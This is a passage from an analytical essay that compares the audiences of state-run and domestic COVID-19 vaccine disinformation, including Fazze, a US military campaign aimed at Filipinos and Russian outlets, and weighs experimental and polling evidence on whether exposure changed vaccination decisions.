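These figures also bear on the dispute about the twelve activists. The flagged links received 0.3 per cent of views, six times the 0.05 per cent that Bickert attributed to the twelve. If the two percentages covered the same posts and months, the twelve could have received at most a sixth of the views of flagged misinformation. Their coverage differs, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it makes 73 per cent look much too high as a share of what people saw.

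The data cover only links that many people viewed, so they leave out most obscure sites. They also leave out comments and memes posted as pictures, so Fazze's chimpanzee memes would not have appeared in them. Fact-checkers, in turn, flag only what they have time to examine.

### Domestic audiences after the campaigns ended

American vaccine sceptics continued to gain followers after Fazze and the US military had stopped their campaigns. The German Marshall Fund's *Daily Wire, Children's Health Defense Capitalize on Vaccine-Hesitant Messaging* found that Kennedy and his organisation, Children's Health Defense, more than doubled their Twitter followings during 2021, although Twitter had a rule for banning accounts that repeatedly posted vaccine misinformation. In the second half of the year, four of the ten most successful Facebook articles from The Daily Wire, a conservative site, criticised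 vaccine mandates. Many vaccinated people also oppose mandates, so not all of this audience was anti-vaccine.

More recent research shows the same trend on Twitter. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that vaccine-sceptical communities produced about 25 per cent of the sampled tweets before Twitter introduced its rules on vaccine misinformation, and about 60 per cent by the end of 2022. Their posts also spread more easily, with retweets rising from roughly one per 500 followers to one per 200. Their share may have grown partly because other people lost interest in the subject. Still, the trend suggests the sceptics did not need the covert campaigns of 2020 and 2021 to hold an audience.

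### The audiences side by side

The table gives one figure for each main source. Only rows that use the same measure can be compared, and only roughly, because the periods and platforms differ.

| Source | Kind | Measure | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fazze | Covert | Accounts following at least one of its Instagram accounts | About 24,000; no view figures from Facebook for its influencers' videos |
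| US military, Philippines | Covert | Followers of all the military's fake accounts, including those aimed elsewhere | Tens of thousands; Reuters could not determine views |
| US military, Central Asia and Middle East | Covert | Accounts following at least one Facebook page, all subjects | About 22,000 |
| Spamouflage | Covert | Views of a typical video on a new YouTube channel | A few hundred at most; Graphika gave none for the Pfizer videos |
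| "Wilson Edwards" (virus origin) | Covert | Reactions to a typical link | Fewer than 10 |
| Iranian network, 2020 (virus origin) | Covert | Followers of one Instagram account | 485 |
| Sputnik V's Twitter account | Overt | Followers | More than 130,000 |
| Russian embassy in Mexico | Overt | Likes and retweets on 46 vaccine tweets | About 54,000 |
| Global Times on deaths in Norway | Overt | Facebook interactions | At least 7,200 |
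| RT video with Wayne Dupree | Overt, with an American partner | Views | About 22,000 |
| Alex Jones video | Domestic | Views | More than 106,000 |
| The twelve activists | Domestic | Share of views of vaccine content on Facebook | About 0.05%, according to Facebook |
| Incidents the Virality Project tracked | Mostly domestic | Interactions in a median week | 4.6 million |
| V_V | Domestic | Any audience measure | None in Meta's announcement |
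| Links flagged by fact-checkers | Mixed | Facebook views in three months | 8.7 million |
| Chicago Tribune story | Mainstream news | Facebook views | 54.9 million |

### Were the state campaigns really small?

Home-grown anti-vaccine accounts almost certainly had larger audiences than the fake accounts aimed at Americans. One tweet by Robert F. Kennedy Jr. in July 2021, criticising the government's plan to send vaccination workers door to door, received more than 7,000 interactions, according to the Virality Project. All of Fazze's Instagram posts together received about 1,000 likes.

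That answer does not apply to every state campaign, because the open channels had much larger audiences. RT en Español had the most engagement of the more than 900 Russian, Chinese and Iranian accounts that the Alliance for Securing Democracy followed. The Russian embassy in Mexico increased its following by 70 per cent in three months, and the embassy in Argentina by 34 per cent, while both countries were buying Sputnik V. People who followed Russian channels for news of Sputnik V could also see those channels' stories about Pfizer. No Iranian account was among the ten most influential.

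The domestic figures in the table are nearly all American, so they cannot show whether the US military's accounts were a large or small part of what Filipinos read about Sinovac. Judging that would require figures for vaccine-sceptical accounts in the Philippines over the same months.

Investigators may also catch mainly the clumsy campaigns. Fazze and Spamouflage both made obvious language mistakes. A more skilful operator might have attracted a real audience and never appeared in a takedown report. Campaigns can go unnoticed for years, as the one aimed at Filipinos did. But the larger a fake account's audience, the more people there are who might become suspicious and report it. Many small undiscovered campaigns are therefore more likely than one enormous one.

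Platforms also supply much of the evidence for how little the networks they removed achieved, and a company has reason to say that it caught a campaign before many people saw it. Facebook has held back an awkward audience figure at least once. It prepared a report on its most-viewed content for early 2021, with the Tribune story at the top, but did not release it until The New York Times revealed that it existed. The company said it had delayed the report to make "key fixes", according to The Financial Gazette. But the withheld figure was for an American newspaper's story, and publishing it made foreign campaigns look smaller by comparison.

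Paid influencers and private messages are a more serious gap in the audience figures. If even 1% of the Brazilian prankster's three million followers watched the video he apparently made for Fazze, it reached more people than followed the firm's fake Instagram accounts. Outsiders usually can't count how many people see a meme forwarded to relatives on WhatsApp or WeChat. The same is true of domestic rumours, so both totals are too low, and it is unclear which would rise more if the missing views were included.

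The split between foreign and domestic audiences depends on whom researchers credit for a post. The Center for Countering Digital Hate credited a shared article to the person who produced it, so it counted thousands of ordinary users' posts as Mercola's. Facebook's internal study credited the accounts that posted the material. If an American activist shared an RT story, the first method would add the people it reached to Russia's audience, and the second would add them to the domestic audience.

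## Whether exposure changed anyone's decision to be vaccinated

No published study appears to have measured whether any of these campaigns changed people's decisions about a vaccine. A direct test would need records of who saw the posts and who was later vaccinated, and an estimate of what the same people would have done otherwise. Researchers have had only some of this information. In experiments, a few misleading posts can lower people's stated willingness to be vaccinated by one to six percentage points. Whether that mattered outside an experiment depends mostly on how many people saw the posts, so a large effect from the covert campaigns is unlikely. The effect is hardest to judge in the Philippines, where few people were vaccinated by mid-2021 and there were several reasons for that besides any effect of the campaign.

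### What people say after seeing a false claim

*Measuring the impact of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation on vaccination intent* (Loomba et al., 2021) reports a randomised trial with about 4,000 adults in the UK and 4,000 in the United States, run in September 2020, before a vaccine was available in either country. Participants said whether they would accept a vaccine, then answered again after seeing posts. Three-quarters saw false claims from social media, and the rest saw factual posts. Compared with the factual group, the share who would "definitely" accept a vaccine fell by 6.2 percentage points in the UK and 6.4 in the United States, with a margin of error of a little over two points. Claims that sounded scientific were associated with larger falls, which is relevant to Fazze's table of supposedly leaked death figures.

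Because participants were randomly assigned to see different posts, the difference is good evidence that the posts changed people's answers. But the factual posts may have made some people more willing, which would account for part of the gap. Someone who moves from "definitely" to "probably" may still get vaccinated. The participants answered immediately, so the trial can't show whether the effect lasted until they were offered a vaccine. Heidi Larson, one of the researchers, acknowledged that the study "can't replicate a real-world social media platform environment", according to Imperial College London's *Exposure to misinformation could make people refuse a COVID-19 vaccine*. Trial participants are asked to look at posts that they could ignore while scrolling through Facebook.

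Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand, whose 2024 study supplied the Facebook viewing figures in the previous section, found a smaller effect from less exposure. They showed 8,603 Americans either a neutral post or one of 40 items that fact-checkers had debunked. Seeing one debunked item lowered people's intention to be vaccinated by 1.5 points on average, according to VaccineNation, a news site about vaccines. The effect was about the same across ages and parties.

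A second experiment, with 10,122 people, tested 90 widely shared stories about vaccines, many of them accurate. The only feature that consistently predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was bad for a person's health. Headlines that suggested this lowered intentions to be vaccinated whether or not they were accurate, and whether the source was mainstream or dubious made no significant difference. Iyer (2024), in *Reviewing New Science on Social Media, Misinformation, and Partisan Assortment*, notes that a false item did not reduce intentions simply because it was false.

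The open state channels may therefore have mattered more than one would expect from their mostly factual coverage. RT's headline about deaths in a Spanish nursing home was the kind that lowered intentions to be vaccinated in the experiment. The result is harder to apply to the US military's claim that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin, because that claim concerned religious law more than health. An experiment on Americans is also weak evidence of how Muslims in Uzbekistan would respond to it.

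### Multiplying persuasion by views

A very persuasive post that nobody sees has no effect. Allen, Watts and Rand therefore combined their experimental results with Facebook's viewing figures. They could not test the headlines of all 13,206 links, so they used ratings by ordinary people and language-processing software to predict how persuasive each one would be, as MIT Sloan explains. The calculation is then

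average effect per user = (views₁ × effect₁ + views₂ × effect₂ + …) / number of users

The links that fact-checkers had flagged received 8.7 million views among about 233 million American users, or 0.037 views per user. If each view lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 points, as in the first experiment, the average fall would be about 0.06 points (0.037 × 1.5). The researchers estimated a fall of 0.05 points, using a separate prediction for each link.

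For links that raised doubts about vaccines but that fact-checkers had not flagged, they estimated a fall of 2.28 points, 46 times the fall from flagged links. The unflagged links were less persuasive per view, but CIDRAP reports that people saw them hundreds of millions of times. Even if each view lowered intentions by 1.5 points, a fall of 2.28 points would require about 350 million views, which is consistent with that report. The Chicago Tribune's story about the doctor who died had 54.9 million views, or 0.24 per user. If its headline lowered intentions by only half a point per view, it lowered them more overall than all the flagged links together.

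The researchers also estimated that about 3 million more Americans would have been vaccinated if nobody had seen the sceptical links. This is lower than the 5.4 million obtained by multiplying 2.3 per cent by 233 million users, presumably because they allowed for people who did not act on their stated intentions. MIT Sloan calls this part of the analysis exploratory, and it deserves less confidence than the 46-fold difference.

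The estimate may be too high, partly because the calculation adds up views as if each had its full effect. A person who sees the same headline five times probably does not become five times as doubtful. The experiments also measured intentions straight after exposure, and some participants had already been vaccinated, unlike most Americans in January 2021. VaccineNation describes the estimate as a lower bound because the data omit videos, photos and posts without links. That would be true if the rest of the calculation were right, but repeated views and fading memories could easily make the true effect smaller than the estimate.

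The comparison between flagged and unflagged links is more reliable, because most of these errors would affect both. It also does not depend on who published a story. A government trying to discourage vaccination in early 2021 would have achieved more by showing one alarming true story to 50 million people than by inventing a hundred stories that few people saw.

### Comparing countries and American states

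*Social media and vaccine hesitancy* (2020), by Steven Wilson and Charles Wiysonge, makes the strongest published claim that foreign disinformation reduces vaccination. It compares countries using World Health Organization annual vaccination figures for 166 countries and ratings, on a five-point scale, of how much foreign disinformation each country faced on social media. A one-point increase on the scale was associated with a drop of two percentage points in average vaccination coverage from one year to the next, and with 15 per cent more negative tweets about vaccines in the median country.

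The ratings come from the Digital Society Project, which asks experts on each country to judge its online politics. Experts can notice things that no database records, but they may also rate a country as heavily targeted because they have read about its measles outbreaks. The scale also covers disinformation on any subject, so a country could score highly because of lies about an election, even if no one abroad mentioned vaccines.

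Confounding is the more serious problem. A country at war, for example, is likely to face hostile propaganda and to have closed clinics and interrupted deliveries. *The use of social media as an influence on vaccination rates*, a plan for a systematic review, lists access to health services, distribution and poverty among the causes of falling coverage. Following the same countries over time controls for characteristics that stay constant, but not for a crisis that brings both propaganda and shortages.

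The vaccination figures also predate COVID-19 vaccines, as a University of Washington summary notes. They mostly concern childhood injections that parents had known for decades. People may be easier to frighten about a new vaccine, or more eager to have one during a pandemic, so we can't assume the two-point estimate applies to COVID-19 vaccines. *Social media is feeding the anti-vaccination movement*, a summary from Wilson's own university, Brandeis, claims more than the regression shows. It describes much of the vaccine talk on Twitter and Facebook as fake information from bots and foreign adversaries, a claim that the later bot studies do not support.

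Research on actual COVID-19 vaccinations in the United States found no such link. In *Misinformation versus Facts*, Lyu, Zheng and Luo (2021) combined nearly four million tweets with a location and official vaccination data from 19 April to 30 June 2021. They compared states at each point in time and averaged the results, allowing for differences in education, demographics and the severity of the epidemic. States where a larger share of Twitter users had posted links to fake news did not have significantly lower vaccination rates. *Lack of evidence for correlation between COVID-19 infodemic and vaccine acceptance* (2021) reports a similar result.

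But Lyu and colleagues also found that vaccination was lower where more users posted links to reliable news. They suggest that seeing other people endorse a vaccine online may put some people off. It seems at least as likely that an unmeasured difference between states produced this association, and such a difference could also hide a real effect. Their data also recorded who posted links, not who read them. The null result is some evidence against a very large effect but could not rule out a small one.

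### Russian accounts in the 2016 election

The closest thing to a direct test of a state campaign's effect on people's decisions concerns voting rather than vaccination. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) combined survey answers from 1,496 American Twitter users with a record of the posts that had appeared in their feeds. A survey company questioned these users in April 2016 and again shortly before the presidential election, then asked how they had voted. The researchers could therefore check whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds had changed their minds more than others.

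About 63 per cent of the users had at least one Russian post in their feeds, which suggests that some 32 million Americans could have seen one. But 1 per cent of the users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposures, and 10 per cent for almost all of them. In the last month of the campaign, users received an average of about four Russian posts a day, though the typical user received none. By comparison, they received an average of 106 posts a day from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. People who called themselves strong Republicans received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents, so the agency's posts went mostly to people who already supported Donald Trump.

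Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's votes, their positions on eight issues or how far apart they thought the candidates were. They also tested how large an effect their data could exclude, because failing to find an effect does not show that it is small. For the vote, the best estimate was a fall of 0.18 points in support for Trump, with a range from a fall of 1.15 to a rise of 0.78.

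That range is narrow for a survey, but it still allows for an effect on many people. If a vaccine campaign lowered uptake by half a percentage point among 70 million people, 350,000 fewer would be vaccinated, and a study like this one would probably miss the effect. Eady and colleagues also stress that they did not assign exposure at random. Following people over time only partly corrects for the differences between heavy users of political Twitter and everyone else. The data also show which posts appeared in people's feeds, but not which ones they read.

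The 2016 election differed from the vaccine campaigns in several ways. Most Americans already supported a party and had known of both candidates for decades, whereas nobody had a settled opinion of Sinovac's vaccine in the summer of 2020. People may be easier to persuade on a new question. American voters also saw the Russian posts among a great deal of other political news, and nobody has measured how much other Tagalog content competed with the military's posts. The study covers only text on Twitter, so it doesn't measure the effect of memes or paid influencers on YouTube.

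The concentration of exposure is more likely to apply here, since people who already distrust China are the most likely to follow an account that attacks it. Most users in the study who received the Russian posts did so because someone they followed had retweeted them, so the campaign's follower count greatly understated its audience.

### Why so few Filipinos were vaccinated in June 2021

In June 2021, President Duterte of the Philippines said on television, "You choose, vaccine or I will have you jailed." According to TimesLIVE, 2.1 million of the country's 114 million people, less than 2 per cent, were fully vaccinated, against a government target of 70 million. Duterte blamed Filipinos for "not heeding the government". Reuters wrote that his outburst came "in the wake of" the American campaign. It did come afterwards, but the timing doesn't show whether the two were connected.

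A shortage of vaccine explains much of the low figure. By about the start of May, just over seven million doses had reached the country, around five million from Sinovac. At two doses each, that was enough for about 3.5 million people, or one in twenty of those the government wanted to vaccinate. More arrived in the following weeks, but many people were still waiting. In the month of Duterte's threat, 43 per cent of adults told the polling firm Pulse Asia that they would get vaccinated, and only 5 per cent said they already had been, according to Philstar's *Pulse Asia* (2021).

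Even while vaccines were scarce, reluctance mattered, because clinics could have had doses left over if the people at the front of the queue were unwilling, while others waited. Once supplies improved, the Philippines would struggle to vaccinate 70 million people if a third of adults refused. The World Bank (2021) found that Filipinos were significantly less willing to be vaccinated than people in other countries in the region, and several surveys had similar results.

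The polls in the table come from Pulse Asia, Social Weather Stations (SWS) and OCTA Research, as reported by Rappler, Philstar, GMA News' *SWS* and the Senate of the Philippines' *De Lima urges Duterte gov't* (2021).

| Poll | Willing | Unsure | Unwilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse Asia, published January 2021 | Not reported | Not reported | 47% |
| Pulse Asia, 22 February to 3 March | 16% | 23% | 61% |
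| SWS, 28 April to 2 May | 32% | 35% | 33% |
| Pulse Asia, 7 to 16 June | 43%, plus 5% already vaccinated | 16% | 36% |
| OCTA, July | Not reported | Not reported | 16% |
| OCTA, 11 to 16 September | Not reported | Not reported | 22% |

All of these polls were taken after the campaign began in the spring of 2020, so they can't show whether willingness fell when it started. The pollsters also asked different questions. SWS, for example, specified a free vaccine that the Philippine regulator had approved, which probably made people more willing. Pulse Asia's polls are the safest to compare with one another.

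Refusal rose by 14 points over the winter, while the military's accounts were active. The same months brought news of the deaths in Norway and the arrival of the first Sinovac doses. Refusal then fell by 25 points between February and June, although the Pentagon's messages about vaccines continued until August, by its account. By September, OCTA's figure for refusal was rising again. The campaign may have slowed the spring decline in refusal, but the large changes in opinion do not match its start and end.

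### Dengue, China and the fear of side effects

Filipinos had reasons to be wary before the American military began posting about Sinovac, including the earlier dengue vaccine scare. A Manila Bulletin column that condemned the American campaign said that confidence was already low after that controversy. Both the scare and a campaign aimed at Filipinos could help explain the gap between the Philippines and its neighbours. Separating their effects would require comparable surveys of several countries from before and after the spring of 2020.

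The reasons people gave for not wanting a vaccine fit the dengue explanation better than they fit #Chinaangvirus. In the SWS poll, 30 per cent of the unwilling mentioned side effects and 20 per cent said they might die or had heard of deaths, according to the Manila Bulletin. Others thought they were too old or too ill. Distrust of China was not among the leading answers. This evidence is not decisive, because people often don't know where a fear came from, and a post calling a vaccine fake could leave someone with a vague worry about safety.

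Refusal also varied little between groups. In Pulse Asia's February poll, it ranged from 56 to 63 per cent across regions and from 59 to 68 per cent across social classes, the Manila Bulletin (2021) reported. Pulse Asia conducts these interviews face to face, so its samples are not limited to people who are online. If posts on Twitter had been a main cause of refusal, it would probably have been higher among the kinds of people who use Twitter. However, people also pass on rumours they see online to their neighbours, which would make any such difference smaller.

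Filipinos did distrust China, and Esperanza Cabral, a former health secretary, told Reuters that they were unwilling to trust Sinovac's vaccine. The polling evidence for this is less clear. When SWS asked 1,200 adults that spring which country's vaccines they would choose, 63 per cent named the United States. But when it asked about brands, 39 per cent chose Sinovac and 33 per cent Pfizer, according to GMA News. Respondents could give more than one answer. Even among those who preferred American vaccines, 41 per cent chose Sinovac and 43 per cent Pfizer, ABS-CBN News reported.

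Some of these people may not have known that Sinovac was Chinese, or may have named the brand they had heard of or could get. Still, after about a year of secret American messages against Chinese vaccines, Sinovac was the most popular brand in the country. Its lead might have been larger without the campaign, but the campaign had not made Sinovac unacceptable to most people who wanted a vaccine.

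### How large could the American campaign's effect have been?

To lower willingness to be vaccinated by one percentage point among the 70 million people in the government's target, the campaign would have had to change the minds of 700,000. A rough estimate using Allen, Watts and Rand's method is that this would take about 47 million views, if each view lowered willingness by 1.5 points. The military's fake accounts had tens of thousands of followers in total, some of them in other countries. If 50,000 Filipinos each saw ten posts, and every post had its full effect, 7,500 people would no longer intend to be vaccinated.

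The true number could be far from 7,500 in either direction. Retweets may have taken the posts well beyond the accounts' followers, as they did for the Russian trolls in 2016. Some of the followers may have been fake, and many of the real ones probably disliked China already. The 1.5-point figure comes from Americans who read debunked stories, and Filipinos who remembered the dengue scare may have been easier to frighten. But to cause a large part of the reluctance in the polls, the campaign would have needed an audience hundreds or thousands of times bigger than its known following suggests.

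Even if the American campaign dissuaded only a small share of Filipinos from being vaccinated, some of them could have died. Cabral said she was sure that many people had died of COVID-19 unnecessarily, but she was talking about distrust of the vaccine and had not known about the American operation. Timothy Caulfield, a public policy expert at the University of Alberta, called the campaign "misinformation that killed people" in an interview for Scientific American's *The Pentagon’s Antivaccine Propaganda Endangered Public Health and Tarnished U.S. Credibility*. That is quite possible, given how many Filipinos died, but the article supports it with general evidence about vaccine misinformation in the United States and gives no estimate for the Philippines.

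Nuurrianti Jalli, a media researcher, was more cautious in Fulcrum's *The Pentagon's Disinformation War*, writing that the campaign "likely exacerbated" existing difficulties. An effect in that direction is plausible, since nothing in the experiments suggests that calling a vaccine fake would make people more willing to have it. Jalli did not measure the size of the effect, Reuters could not determine it, and no later estimate seems to have been published.

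X could narrow the uncertainty, because its records may still show how many people in the Philippines saw posts from the 300 accounts it removed, and roughly where those people were. Researchers could then check whether vaccination was slower in the places with more views, after allowing for how many doses each place had received. This comparison would be difficult if the views were concentrated in Manila, which differs from the rest of the country in many other ways. A count of views would at least show whether 7,500 or 700,000 is closer to the truth.

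### Doubt about one vaccine can spread to others

The campaign targeted one country's products, but the calculation so far treats it as an attack on vaccination in general. A person who came to distrust Sinovac might refuse every vaccine or might want a different one. Public health experts mostly worry about the first response, which they call spillover. TimesLIVE cites recent academic research that found that people who became sceptical of one vaccine often became less certain about others. *Online Media Use and COVID-19 Vaccination in Real-World Personal Networks* notes that the arguments over COVID-19 vaccines also affected how people approached routine childhood ones.

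The dengue scare was a case of spillover. But it involved a national vaccination programme and years of news coverage, so it does not show that a few hundred Twitter accounts could have the same effect.

There is also evidence that people switched brands. Jalli writes that most Filipinos reportedly rejected the Chinese vaccines and crowded into centres that offered Pfizer's. "Most" is hard to reconcile with the SWS poll, but a minority who cared strongly about the brand could account for the crowds. Because of such preferences, the government stopped announcing which vaccine a centre would offer. The American officers may have seen a Filipino who held out for Pfizer as a success, but holding out meant more time without protection, because American vaccines did not become widely available until early 2022.

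Switching to another brand becomes harder if campaigns attack different ones. Between them, the campaigns of 2020 and 2021 disparaged AstraZeneca's, Pfizer's and the Chinese vaccines, and each sponsor may have wanted people to choose another product. Someone who saw all of this material would have had a reason to distrust nearly every vaccine on offer, even if no sponsor intended that. It isn't known how many people saw it all, and the covert parts had small audiences.

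The discovery of a campaign can itself do damage, as it did with the CIA's fake vaccination programme in Pakistan. Eady and colleagues point out that a foreign campaign can have an effect through the reaction it provokes, even if its posts persuade nobody. Far more Filipinos probably heard about the American posts from the news in June 2024 than ever saw one on Twitter, and they learned that a foreign military had lied to them about a vaccine. Surveys of confidence in vaccines from before and after that month could show whether the news made them more suspicious of the next vaccine.
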